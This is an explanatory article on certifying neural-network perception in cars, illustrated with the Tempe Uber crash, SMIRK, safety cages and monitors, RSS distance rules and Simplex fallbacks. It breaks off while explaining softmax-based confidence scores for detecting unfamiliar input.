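# Testing the safety of machine learning in cars: runtime safety cages and simulated test cases

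## Why neural networks in cars are hard to certify

Cars that brake for pedestrians or drive themselves depend on software that finds people, vehicles and lane markings in sensor data. Engineers now build much of that software from neural networks, which are programs with millions of numerical parameters set by training on example images. Certifying such a program means convincing an approval authority or an independent assessor that it is safe enough for the road. For ordinary software, engineers normally do this by writing down what the program must do, reviewing the code and testing every requirement. But a neural network has no section of code that defines a pedestrian, so a reviewer cannot check the definition by reading the code. Manufacturers therefore also rely on components that monitor the network while the car drives, and on large numbers of test cases run in a simulator before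 release.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator behind the wheel supervising. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had classified her. The table summarizes the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar made the first detection, and the classifications after that came from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

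| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
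| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, emergency |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software failed to identify her as a person walking into the car's lane. It predicted an object's path from its class and past positions, and it discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. It treated an object newly labelled "other" as stationary, and it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

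When Uber's car detected an emergency, only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. Under these limits, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 41 metres. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres away, which was far enough to stop.

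The NTSB named the operator, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that, by its own estimate, the new version would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The case is awkward for anyone who has to certify such a system because the car reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, and Uber's fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

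### From sensor data to a braking decision

Braking systems combine radar, which measures distance and closing speed well but gives little indication of what an object is, with cameras, which show what an object looks like but give poor distance information. A simple example is SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published it with its code and data in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Its radar logic divides the distance to an object by the closing speed to get the time to collision (TTC). For example, an object 60 metres ahead, approached at 15 metres per second, has a TTC of 4 seconds. Once the TTC drops below 4 seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, the detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian and a safety cage does not reject the result, the car brakes at full force.

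SMIRK's detector is from a widely used family of networks called YOLO. It divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts rectangular boxes that may contain an object, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network learns to detect pedestrians without hand-written rules about features such as heads or legs, using images in which every pedestrian is already marked with the correct box. During training, a cost function measures how far the predicted boxes are from the correct ones, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the network's roughly 7.5 million parameters to reduce this error. SMIRK's training goes through the whole set of images ten times.

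After training, the engineers pick a threshold, and the software ignores every box that scores below it. Borg and colleagues chose 0.448, which kept false alarms on their validation images within a target of one per thousand images. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn against reading a score of 0.9 as "right nine times out of ten", because a network can be wrong with high confidence and its raw scores are not a reliable sign of failure.

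Engineers measure a detector by comparing its boxes with the correct ones, usually using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.6. Borg and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5, so this box counts as a true positive, a predicted box that matches a real pedestrian. A box 20 pixels too far to the right would have an IoU of 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33, and would count as a false positive, a box that matches no pedestrian. A false negative is a pedestrian the detector missed, and a true negative is the correct absence of a box.

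The detection that was 20 pixels off had still found the right person, and the car should brake if that person were on a collision course. Many evaluations would also count the unmatched pedestrian as a false negative. Borg and colleagues count a false negative only when the detector drew no box in the image, so they record fewer misses. True negatives can't be counted sensibly, because any image contains countless places with neither a pedestrian nor a box, so developers report false positives per image instead of a false positive rate.

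### Who is driving, and where

The harm from a wrong detection depends partly on who is watching the road. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) uses a scale of driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At levels 1 and 2, a driver assistance system brakes, steers or accelerates while the human driver watches the road throughout. From level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task, although at level 3 a person must stay ready to take over. SMIRK is a level 1 system. Uber was developing an ADS and had put an operator in the car because the system was unfinished.

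Except at level 5, every such system has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. Defining an ODD is useful only if the system can handle what turns up within it. SMIRK's ODD covers only a single-lane country road on a clear day, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Uber restricted its tests around Tempe to premapped routes off the highway, speeds up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow, but set no restriction on light. The crash therefore happened inside the ODD, on a street where people could be expected to cross, but the software was not designed to account for people crossing between crosswalks.

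### Two hazards that pull against each other

A braking system can fail to brake for a person on a collision course, or it can brake hard when there is no need to. Borg and colleagues call the first hazard a missed pedestrian and the second ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, since the driver can still press the pedal. They rated ghost braking as somewhat less severe, though possibly fatal, and almost impossible to control, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

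Lowering the detection threshold makes the car miss fewer people but brake for more false detections. If a person in a dark coat at dusk scores 0.40 and a road sign scores 0.42, any threshold low enough to detect the person also makes the car brake for the sign. Requiring confirmation over several images filters out some false detections but delays braking. Five images at ten per second take half a second, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels another 7.5 metres. More training data, another sensor or a better network can reduce both missed and false detections.

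False alarms also add up quickly. A detector running continuously at ten images per second, with one false positive per thousand images, would produce 36 false alarms an hour. SMIRK avoids most of these by using the detector only when the radar has found something on a collision course.

Uber's engineers faced the same choice. They worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so they built in a one-second pause, called "action suppression", between detecting an emergency and braking. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Volvo's own emergency braking might have provided a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same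 frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between competing commands.

The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The operator had spent 34 percent of the moving part of the trip looking towards the bottom of the centre console. SMIRK can reasonably assume that the driver is able to brake, because that person is actually driving. The assumption is much weaker for someone who has watched a machine drive the same loop without incident, and it cannot be made at all for a finished ADS.

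### Three standards for three kinds of failure

Carmakers have long had a standard for safety-critical electronics, ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). It covers malfunctions, including random chip failures and systematic failures such as programming errors. Developers assign one of four integrity levels, from A (least strict) to D (most strict). The standard is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended.

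ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers call SOTIF, covers hazards that can arise even when every component is working. These hazards come from functional insufficiencies: the specification has a gap, or the technology isn't good enough at what the specification requires. An insufficiency may have no effect until some circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. ISO gives the example of ghost braking, in which an emergency braking system with no faulty components mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

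The Tempe crash is mostly a SOTIF case, by analogy, since SOTIF and ISO 26262 both apply to series-production cars and Uber's was a prototype. A team could have followed ISO 26262 perfectly and still built the same car. The lack of any provision for people crossing mid-block was a gap in the specification, and the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The operator's inattention fits under reasonably foreseeable misuse.

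ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that contain AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full International Standard. ISO 21448 already lists machine learning as a source of insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements for them, and a life cycle for datasets. It also covers AI unrelated to perception, which ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. It has to be used with the other standards because it leaves hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to them.

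A successor to ISO 26262 is in working draft. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. A preliminary project for a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, followed in March 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800 states that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. It leaves each project to construct its own assurance argument instead. This argument is the core of a safety case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the car brakes for pedestrians within its ODD. It is supported by narrower claims about the training data, the trained network and the network's behaviour once installed, each backed by test results or reviews, so an assessor can dispute a particular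 step. The safety case for SMIRK's recognition component, one part of a braking system for a nearly empty road, draws on 34 items, including requirements, datasets and test logs.

### When the specification is a set of examples

One requirement from that safety case shows a limit of the older way of testing. The recognition component must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the radar returns a TTC below 4 seconds. The comparison with 4 seconds is an ordinary if-statement with two branches. ISO defines branch coverage as the percentage of a program's branches that a test executes, so a tester can reach 100% by trying 3.9 and 4.1 seconds.

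A neural network that identifies pedestrians performs nearly the same sequence of arithmetic on every image, without separate branches for different cases, so testing it on one picture of an empty field runs almost all of the code and reveals almost nothing. No document defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the developers used examples instead. They took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue (six adults in various clothes, a child and a construction worker) and moved each through 616 combinations of speed, direction and position, which produced 4,928 scenarios. They trained the network on three of the figures and kept the other five for testing.

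If the detector finds all eight figures every time, that is good evidence about those figures and about people who share the features the network relies on, but nobody knows which features those are. Someone carrying an umbrella is plainly a pedestrian, but testers cannot tell from the 4,928 scenarios whether the requirement holds for that person. They also cannot try every possible input. SMIRK's camera delivers 752 × 480 pixels, and even in greyscale, with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has about 870,000 digits. Nearly all of these images would be noise, but no one has a rule for picking out the ones that could occur on a road.

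In practice, developers set a maximum failure rate rather than requiring the system to be right in all cases. SMIRK's detector may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. An average like this can hide failures on a particular group. If one test image in twenty showed a child, and the detector missed every child and nobody else, it would miss 5 percent and pass. Borg and colleagues therefore also report results separately for groups including children, women, men and runners, but this can miss failures in groups that nobody thought to list.

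Runtime monitoring is meant for situations that nobody foresaw. A monitor checks the input the car is receiving at that moment, so it can help in such situations if it detects some sign that the network's output is unreliable. In the Tempe crash, the classification changed back and forth several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, while the car still had room to stop. A check for unstable labels might have slowed the car. Whether such a check would make a good monitor depends on how often labels also change for harmless objects, because each false alarm could cause ghost braking.

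Simulated testing can supply the numbers needed to answer that kind of question before a car is on sale, in situations too dangerous to stage with a real person. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its switched-off emergency braking would have responded, with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Because Volvo's model assumed ideal sensors, the simulation is evidence about the timing and force of the braking, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the camera and radar would have recognised a woman with a bicycle in the dark.

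## Where a safety cage sits and what it does

A safety cage lets a car use a neural network that nobody can check in full. One or more monitors check many times a second whether the network can still be trusted. When they raise an alarm, ordinary program logic blocks, limits or replaces the network's output; otherwise the output passes through unchanged. A cage made of a few rules about distance and speed is simple enough for engineers to review line by line, but some cages contain a neural network of their own, which makes them harder to review.

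### From flight control to cars

Engineers put safety cages on robots and aircraft before they put them on cars. *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues) describes systems in both fields whose makers could not fully validate a controller beforehand, so a cage overrode it when it developed a fault or issued a dangerous command. Aircraft researchers also began studying neural networks early. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reviews 64 papers on checking safety-critical systems that learn. Of these, 29 dated from 2002 to 2007 and dealt mostly with networks that adapt an aircraft's flight controls, while 25 dated from 2013 to 2016 and dealt mostly with cars.

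Safety cages appealed to carmakers partly because they might make it easier to comply with ISO 26262, which lets developers split a safety requirement between redundant components. According to the review, Heckemann and colleagues argued that the cage could meet the strict integrity level because it is comparatively simple, while the complicated driving function would need only ordinary quality management. Adler and colleagues proposed identifying the most critical combinations of behaviour and situation and building a cage for each. This makes each cage easier to justify, but a car may need many of them.

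The review came out of SMILE, a Swedish project run by the research institute RISE with Volvo Cars, the truck maker AB Volvo and two engineering firms. The project held six workshops with industry and surveyed 49 practitioners. Participants in the workshops favoured a cage that compares each input with the training data and, if the input is too unfamiliar, switches the car to a "safe track" containing no machine learning. Borg and colleagues gave three reasons for pursuing it: the participants wanted it, carmakers already used cages in physical vehicles, and deep learning seemed mature enough to detect unfamiliar input. These were good reasons to try the idea, but the project had not yet built anything to test it.

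According to *Public Report SMILE III*, by Borg, Bui and colleagues, SMILE II then built several cages and tried them in simulators. It also produced a method for comparing monitors, which the project's papers, such as *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019), call supervisors. SMILE III aimed to turn the cage into a reference architecture and working prototypes. Borg and Henriksson, who worked on the SMIRK braking system, co-wrote the SMILE III report.

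### Four places for a monitor

Sensor data enters a perception network, which computes a long series of internal values and then outputs a result, such as a list of pedestrians. Other software turns that result into a driving command. A monitor can sit at any of these points.

| Place | What goes in | What the monitor checks | What comes out | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | images or other raw data | sensor defects, resemblance to the training data | input accepted or rejected | errors on ordinary-looking input |
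| Internal activations | values computed inside the network | resemblance to patterns recorded in training | result accepted or rejected | errors that produce a normal pattern |
| Network output | boxes, labels and scores | consistency over time or with another source | result accepted, or an inconsistency reported | steady errors, objects that every source misses |
| Driving command | the command, plus measured speeds and distances | whether the command stays within safe limits | the same command or a safer one | anything missing from the measurements |

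### Checking the input

The simplest input monitors use standard image processing. Engineers measure the range of brightness and camera noise in normal images, and the monitor rejects new images outside that range. Ferreira and colleagues report that such checks work well for sensor defects and changes in light or weather, and that researchers have used one to find water droplets in driving images. But these checks won't detect an unusual scene, such as an overturned truck, if the image's brightness and noise are normal.

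An autoencoder can capture more of an image's content. It is a neural network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image. Its developers train it on the same kind of images as the pedestrian detector, so it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor compares the rebuilt image with the original and rejects the input if the difference exceeds a threshold. Researchers used this method in a simulator to detect unexpected conditions, such as weather changes, and so anticipate when an automated car would misbehave.

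The weakness is that the autoencoder and the detector are different networks. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images can learn different features. The detector may therefore fail on an image that the autoencoder rebuilds almost perfectly, and the monitor may reject images that the detector handles correctly.

Other monitors are trained on the driving system's own failures. Kuhn and colleagues trained one on sequences that led to earlier takeovers by a person. It uses camera images and data on the car's state to predict when a person will have to take over. This kind of monitor is specific to the system it monitors, and it needs a record of past failures, which contains no examples of kinds of failure that have never happened.

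How the car can usefully respond to an alarm depends on why the input is unfamiliar. If the cause is fog, software may be able to clean up the image, or the car may have a sensor that works better in fog. If a dog runs into the road and the network has no category for dogs, a cleaner image won't help, because every label the network can assign is wrong. If a detector was trained only on summer scenes and a pedestrian appears in a winter coat, the problem is that the person doesn't look like the people in the training data, even though the image is clear and the right label exists.

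Even a perfect test of familiarity would leave many errors undetected. SMIRK's requirements allow its detector to miss some pedestrians, and these can be standing in the kind of scene it was trained on. Such an image contains nothing unfamiliar for an input monitor to detect. The monitor may, however, reject an image with a hot-air balloon above the field, even though the balloon has no bearing on whether to brake. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch rather than how much unfamiliar input.

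Varshney and colleagues, whose work Borg and colleagues discuss in their review, made a related point about classifiers that can decline to answer. Such a classifier should decline in two situations: when the training data has many similar examples but the case lies close to the boundary between two classes, and when the training data has too few similar examples for any answer to be reliable. A familiarity check catches only the second situation, so it can pass a blurred shape that resembles many training examples but is equally likely to be a person or a post.

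Input checking is most useful when the operational design domain (ODD) is clearly defined and the network is reliable inside it. The monitor then enforces a condition that the safety case already depends on, such as SMIRK operating only on clear days. A separate team can build the monitor without access to the network, and replacing the monitor doesn't require any retraining.

The cage can also check only when an error would matter, since rejecting an odd image on an empty road has no benefit. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and colleagues in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances.

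### Checking inside the network and at its output

For every image, a network computes many intermediate values, called activations. A monitor can record which artificial neurons in a layer become active on the training images and raise an alarm when a new image produces a pattern it has not recorded. Storing only whether each neuron was active, rather than its exact value, saves memory. Because the monitor checks how the detector processes an image, it can flag an ordinary-looking image that produces an unusual pattern. However, it raises no alarm if a road sign produces the same pattern as a real pedestrian.

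Choosing which layer to monitor is largely trial and error. Ferreira and colleagues found that the best layer and method vary by dataset, and that there are no agreed guidelines for choosing them. The monitor's developers also need access to the inside of the network, which a carmaker may not have if it buys a sealed detector from a supplier.

Output monitors check whether the results make sense. Kang and colleagues built one that looks for flickering, since a real object should not keep appearing and disappearing in successive video frames. Others learn the normal size of a box in each part of the image, or check the results against logical rules translated from clauses of the highway code. The check for unstable labels that might have helped in Tempe would also be an output monitor. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, however, its output is a steady empty list, which gives these monitors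 nothing to check. A second source of information can expose that kind of error.

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called a dependability cage, which runs two detectors, one on camera images and one on lidar data. Each detector lists the objects it finds, with their class, size, distance and time of measurement. The monitor calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and braking ability, and ignores objects outside that zone. It then matches objects across the two lists if their properties differ by less than set thresholds. An object still unmatched after a time limit counts as an inconsistency, which should trigger a fallback. If both lists are empty, the monitor treats them as consistent.

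The test used a stationary one-eighth-scale model car on a laboratory track. The monitor correctly reported consistent lists when a wooden dummy stood outside the zone and when both detectors found a traffic light. It also correctly reported an inconsistency when the dummy stood inside the zone, placed so that only the lidar-based detector would find it. The comparison logic therefore works in those three scenes.

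The test gives no rate of false alarms or missed errors. Nothing moved, which avoided one of the harder parts of the problem. At 15 metres per second, a lag of a tenth of a second between two sensors puts the same person in positions 1.5 metres apart. The researchers also created the disagreement by choosing where to put the dummy, so the result doesn't show how often a camera and a lidar would disagree when one of them is wrong on a real road. Aslam and colleagues left the fallback itself for later work.

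### Checking the driving command

A safety cage that monitors the driving command doesn't need information about how the network produced it. Kuutti and colleagues built one for a network that controls the accelerator and brake while following another car. The cage checks the time to collision and the time headway, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. When two cars travel nose to tail at the same speed, the gap between them isn't closing, so the time to collision doesn't indicate a risk, but the headway is dangerously short. When the risk is high, the cage sets a minimum amount of braking, and the car applies that minimum or the network's command, whichever brakes harder.

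The cage was tested in simulation on a deliberately weak network. The car crashed six times in ten hours without the cage and not at all in ten hours with it. The cage overrode 360 commands, for a total of 14.4 seconds. A better network, also tested for ten hours, never triggered the cage. These are good results for a cage that interferes so little, but the simulation supplied the distance and speed of the car ahead, so no perception network had to detect that car.

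The best-known rules for checking commands are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It can't promise that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in by traffic has no way to stop the others from hitting it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". For following another car, the condition is a minimum distance d:

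d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is t, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most c. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

In this example, one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car travels 21 metres and speeds up to 22 metres per second. It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The minimum safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, compared with 40 metres under the two-second rule. According to Mobileye's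 *responsibility sensitive safety* page, if the gap gets any smaller, the rear car brakes until the distance is safe again or it has stopped.

The uncertainty lies in the numbers that go into the arithmetic. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists road friction, slopes, bends and overheated brakes among the things that change how fast a car can stop. If hot brakes cut the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the minimum distance grows to about 77 metres. Few people would want to use a car designed for the worst case in every respect. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the ODD into much smaller sets of conditions, each with its own limits, so that the main uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right set.

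They also found that the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision on the way. With the braking figures in the example swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a minimum distance of only 1.25 metres. But the rear car keeps closing in until the two speeds match, 2.5 seconds after the front car starts braking, and by then it has gained 7.5 metres. It would hit the front car well before either stopped. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case, and *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* also extends RSS to cover it.

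### Handing over to a simpler controller

A cage can also replace the network's command, as in the Simplex pattern, which Sha and colleagues introduced in 1994 for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, trusted controller when the machine approaches a dangerous state. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover.

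Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, applied the pattern to two machines controlled by neural networks. They ran the network and the trusted software on one chip but in separate virtual machines, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side would not disable the monitor. The first machine was a pendulum that has to balance upright. The monitor calculates an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. An index of 0 means the pendulum is balanced, and 1 marks the edge of the region from which the simple controller should be able to recover. The simple controller takes over when the index reaches 1 or when the network fails to deliver its command on time.

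The second machine was a small rover that drove itself along a corridor, using lidar to measure the distance to walls and obstacles. As these distances shrank, the cage first capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped the rover. The researchers sent it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the cage sent a stop command within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor without hitting anything.

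The researchers had to set the side limits closer than the front ones because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger limits would have caused many needless stops. The same compromise is needed in cars whenever a cyclist or a parked van is close to their lane.

### What the car does after an alarm

In a brake assistant such as SMIRK, the fallback can be to ignore the detection. This prevents ghost braking if the detection was false. If it was real, the assistant doesn't brake, but the driver still can, just as in a car without the assistant. Rejecting an input therefore reduces the system's benefit but adds no new danger, provided that the driver is watching the road and hasn't come to rely on the assistant.

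In a driverless car, ignoring a doubtful detection may mean driving on towards a person. Rejecting a whole image is no safer by itself, since the car is still moving and has less information about what is ahead. The cage has to choose an action, and the usual choices all have drawbacks. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control to a human can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. From level 4 of the automation scale upwards, the system can't count on a human driver. Aslam and colleagues conclude that such cars must be "fail-operational", meaning they keep driving safely, perhaps with reduced abilities, until they reach a place or state where stopping is safe.

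The car can try milder fallbacks first. It can slow down, which gives it more time and shortens its stopping distance. It can use a backup sensor. If the network can't distinguish a car from a truck, the software can label the object "vehicle", which may be all the detail the braking system needs.

SMILE's safe track without machine learning is harder to achieve in a city car than in the rover. The rover's simple controller needs only distances, which lidar measures directly. A car in a city also has to recognise people and predict where they will go, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that it is hard to design a simple controller that does this without machine learning.

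Developers also have to decide how quickly the cage should act. Suppose a monitor receives ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in a hundred. If every rejection triggered the fallback, the car would react needlessly 360 times an hour. A persistence rule that requires three rejections in a row would reduce this to about once in 28 hours if the errors were independent, but it would delay the reaction by two images. The errors are not independent, because the low sun that spoils one image usually spoils the next, so developers have to measure the benefit on continuous recordings. The rule can also miss a fault that comes and goes. Requiring three rejections in the last five images instead would catch more of these faults.

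The rover had no such rule, so a single stray lidar point could stop it. Nesti and colleagues regard that as a loss of performance, not of safety. This is reasonable for a rover in a corridor, but on a highway the same stop would be ghost braking.

The cage also needs a rule for giving control back. With a single threshold, a system hovering around it would switch back and forth between two controllers, which can itself make a machine unstable. The pendulum's cage avoids this by taking control from the network when the index reaches 1 and returning it only when the index is below 0.1. After a full stop, the rover waits for a person to acknowledge what happened. Kuutti and colleagues' cage returns control automatically once the gap to the car ahead is safe again. A driverless car in patchy fog would need something like the pendulum's two thresholds, so that it doesn't speed up in every clear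 stretch and brake again a few seconds later.

### When the monitor and the network share a blind spot

A monitor is of little use if it fails when the network does. The rover's network and its cage both rely on the same three lidar distances, so if the lidar misses a glass door, the rover drives on and the cage doesn't intervene. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults, which their rover didn't have. The dependability cage has two detectors, but in the laboratory both used the same network design, YOLO Nano, and the distances came from the lidar camera. RSS has the same weakness, because it can't keep a safe distance from a car that the sensors haven't detected.

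The usual answer is diversity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. They say their way of combining sensors would need about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to support a target of one fatality per billion hours, while a purely statistical demonstration would need about a billion hours. A reduction of that size depends on the subsystems failing independently.

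Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person one time in a million. If a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the lidar miss the person, such as heavy spray, both miss the same person about one time in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Testing the systems separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses one pedestrian in a thousand.

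Diversity can come from the design as well as the sensors. Ferreira and colleagues favour having separate people develop the network and the monitor, so that they are less likely to share assumptions. A monitor can also do an easier job than the network, such as checking whether anything solid is in the way without identifying it. None of this guarantees independence, but developers can measure how often the monitor fails on the same cases as the network. The objection is decisive against a cage that relies on the network's own sensor and similar training data, but much weaker against one with its own sensor and a simpler task, as long as tests of the cage and network together support the claim of independence.

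### When one network drives from camera to path

Some developers train a single network to turn camera images directly into a path or into steering and pedal commands. This end-to-end network may not produce a list of pedestrians and vehicles. If it doesn't, the dependability cage has no object lists to compare, and labels can't be checked for flickering. Monitors on the input and activations can stay in place.

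Errors also become harder to define. A detector either finds a pedestrian or doesn't, but a network that predicts a steering angle is always off by some amount. Ferreira and colleagues note that developers therefore have to decide how large a deviation counts as a failure. Even a large deviation may be harmless. Two networks might steer past a parked van at different distances and both be right, so a disagreement between them is weaker evidence of a fault than a disagreement about whether a person is in the road.

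This makes checking the command more important. A cage can still test whether the proposed path keeps a safe distance from everything around the car, but it has to get those distances from somewhere other than the network. In effect, the car needs a second perception system just for the cage, and there is a stronger case for giving that system different sensors. The rover is a very small example. Its network turned lidar distances directly into a speed and a turning rate, and the cage could limit both without information about how the network produced them.

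Ferreira and colleagues describe a fuller version that Cofer and colleagues built for an aircraft that taxis under the control of an end-to-end network. It combines four monitors, which draw on several sensors, conventional computer vision and an autoencoder, and its fallback is to brake. Stopping and waiting is usually safe for an aircraft on a taxiway but not for a car in the middle lane of a highway. An end-to-end car therefore needs a monitor that can reject the network's path and a second way of finding a safe one.

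## How a monitor recognises input the network was not trained for

A monitor that checks whether an input x resembles the training data computes a single score, s(x). The input can be a whole image or one detected object. If a higher score means less resemblance, the monitor rejects the input when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The developers have to choose how to calculate the score and where to set the threshold.

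### Novel input, ODD exits and errors

Researchers call input that differs in kind from the training data out-of-distribution (OOD). The abbreviation is easy to confuse with ODD, the operational design domain. OOD input often comes from outside the ODD, but it can also occur inside it. Knowing whether an input is OOD or outside the ODD is not enough to tell whether the network is wrong.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for the European market as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the detector may fail on it because very few training images contain it. The detector may also fail on a sign with enough training images if it did not learn that sign under the training settings that gave the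 best overall result.

The same distinctions apply to SMIRK, whose ODD is a quiet country road on a clear day at up to 70 km/h.

| Situation | Novel input | Outside the ODD | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian carries an umbrella | yes | no | possibly |
| The car drives at 72 km/h | no | yes | no more often than usual |
| The detector misses an ordinary pedestrian | no | no | yes |
| Heavy snow is falling | yes | yes | possibly |

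No camera monitor can detect that a car is travelling at 72 km/h when its limit is 70 km/h, because the images look much the same at both speeds. Comparing the speedometer reading with the limit detects the excess immediately. Direct sensor checks are best for ODD limits that a sensor can measure, which leaves the familiarity score for conditions that cannot be written as a simple rule.

Input can be novel in different ways. In a covariate shift, the appearance of the input changes but the correct labels do not. This can happen when a network trained on daytime images runs at night, or when a loose camera mount vibrates. Formally, p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. Semantic novelty occurs when the input contains something the network has no category for, such as a dog. Ferreira and colleagues also include deliberate attacks, such as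 black lines painted on a road to imitate lane markings, and expect general-purpose monitors to miss many of them.

### Confidence in the network's answer

The cheapest score uses the network's own confidence. For each class i, a classifier's last layer produces a number zᵢ, and the softmax function converts these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The score is s(x) = 1 − max pᵢ, where pᵢ is the softmax probability of class i. Suppose a network outputs 4 for pedestrian, 1 for vehicle and 0 for road sign. Softmax turns these into 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the score is 0.06 and the monitor accepts the input. The network calculates these probabilities anyway, so the monitor adds almost no computation.

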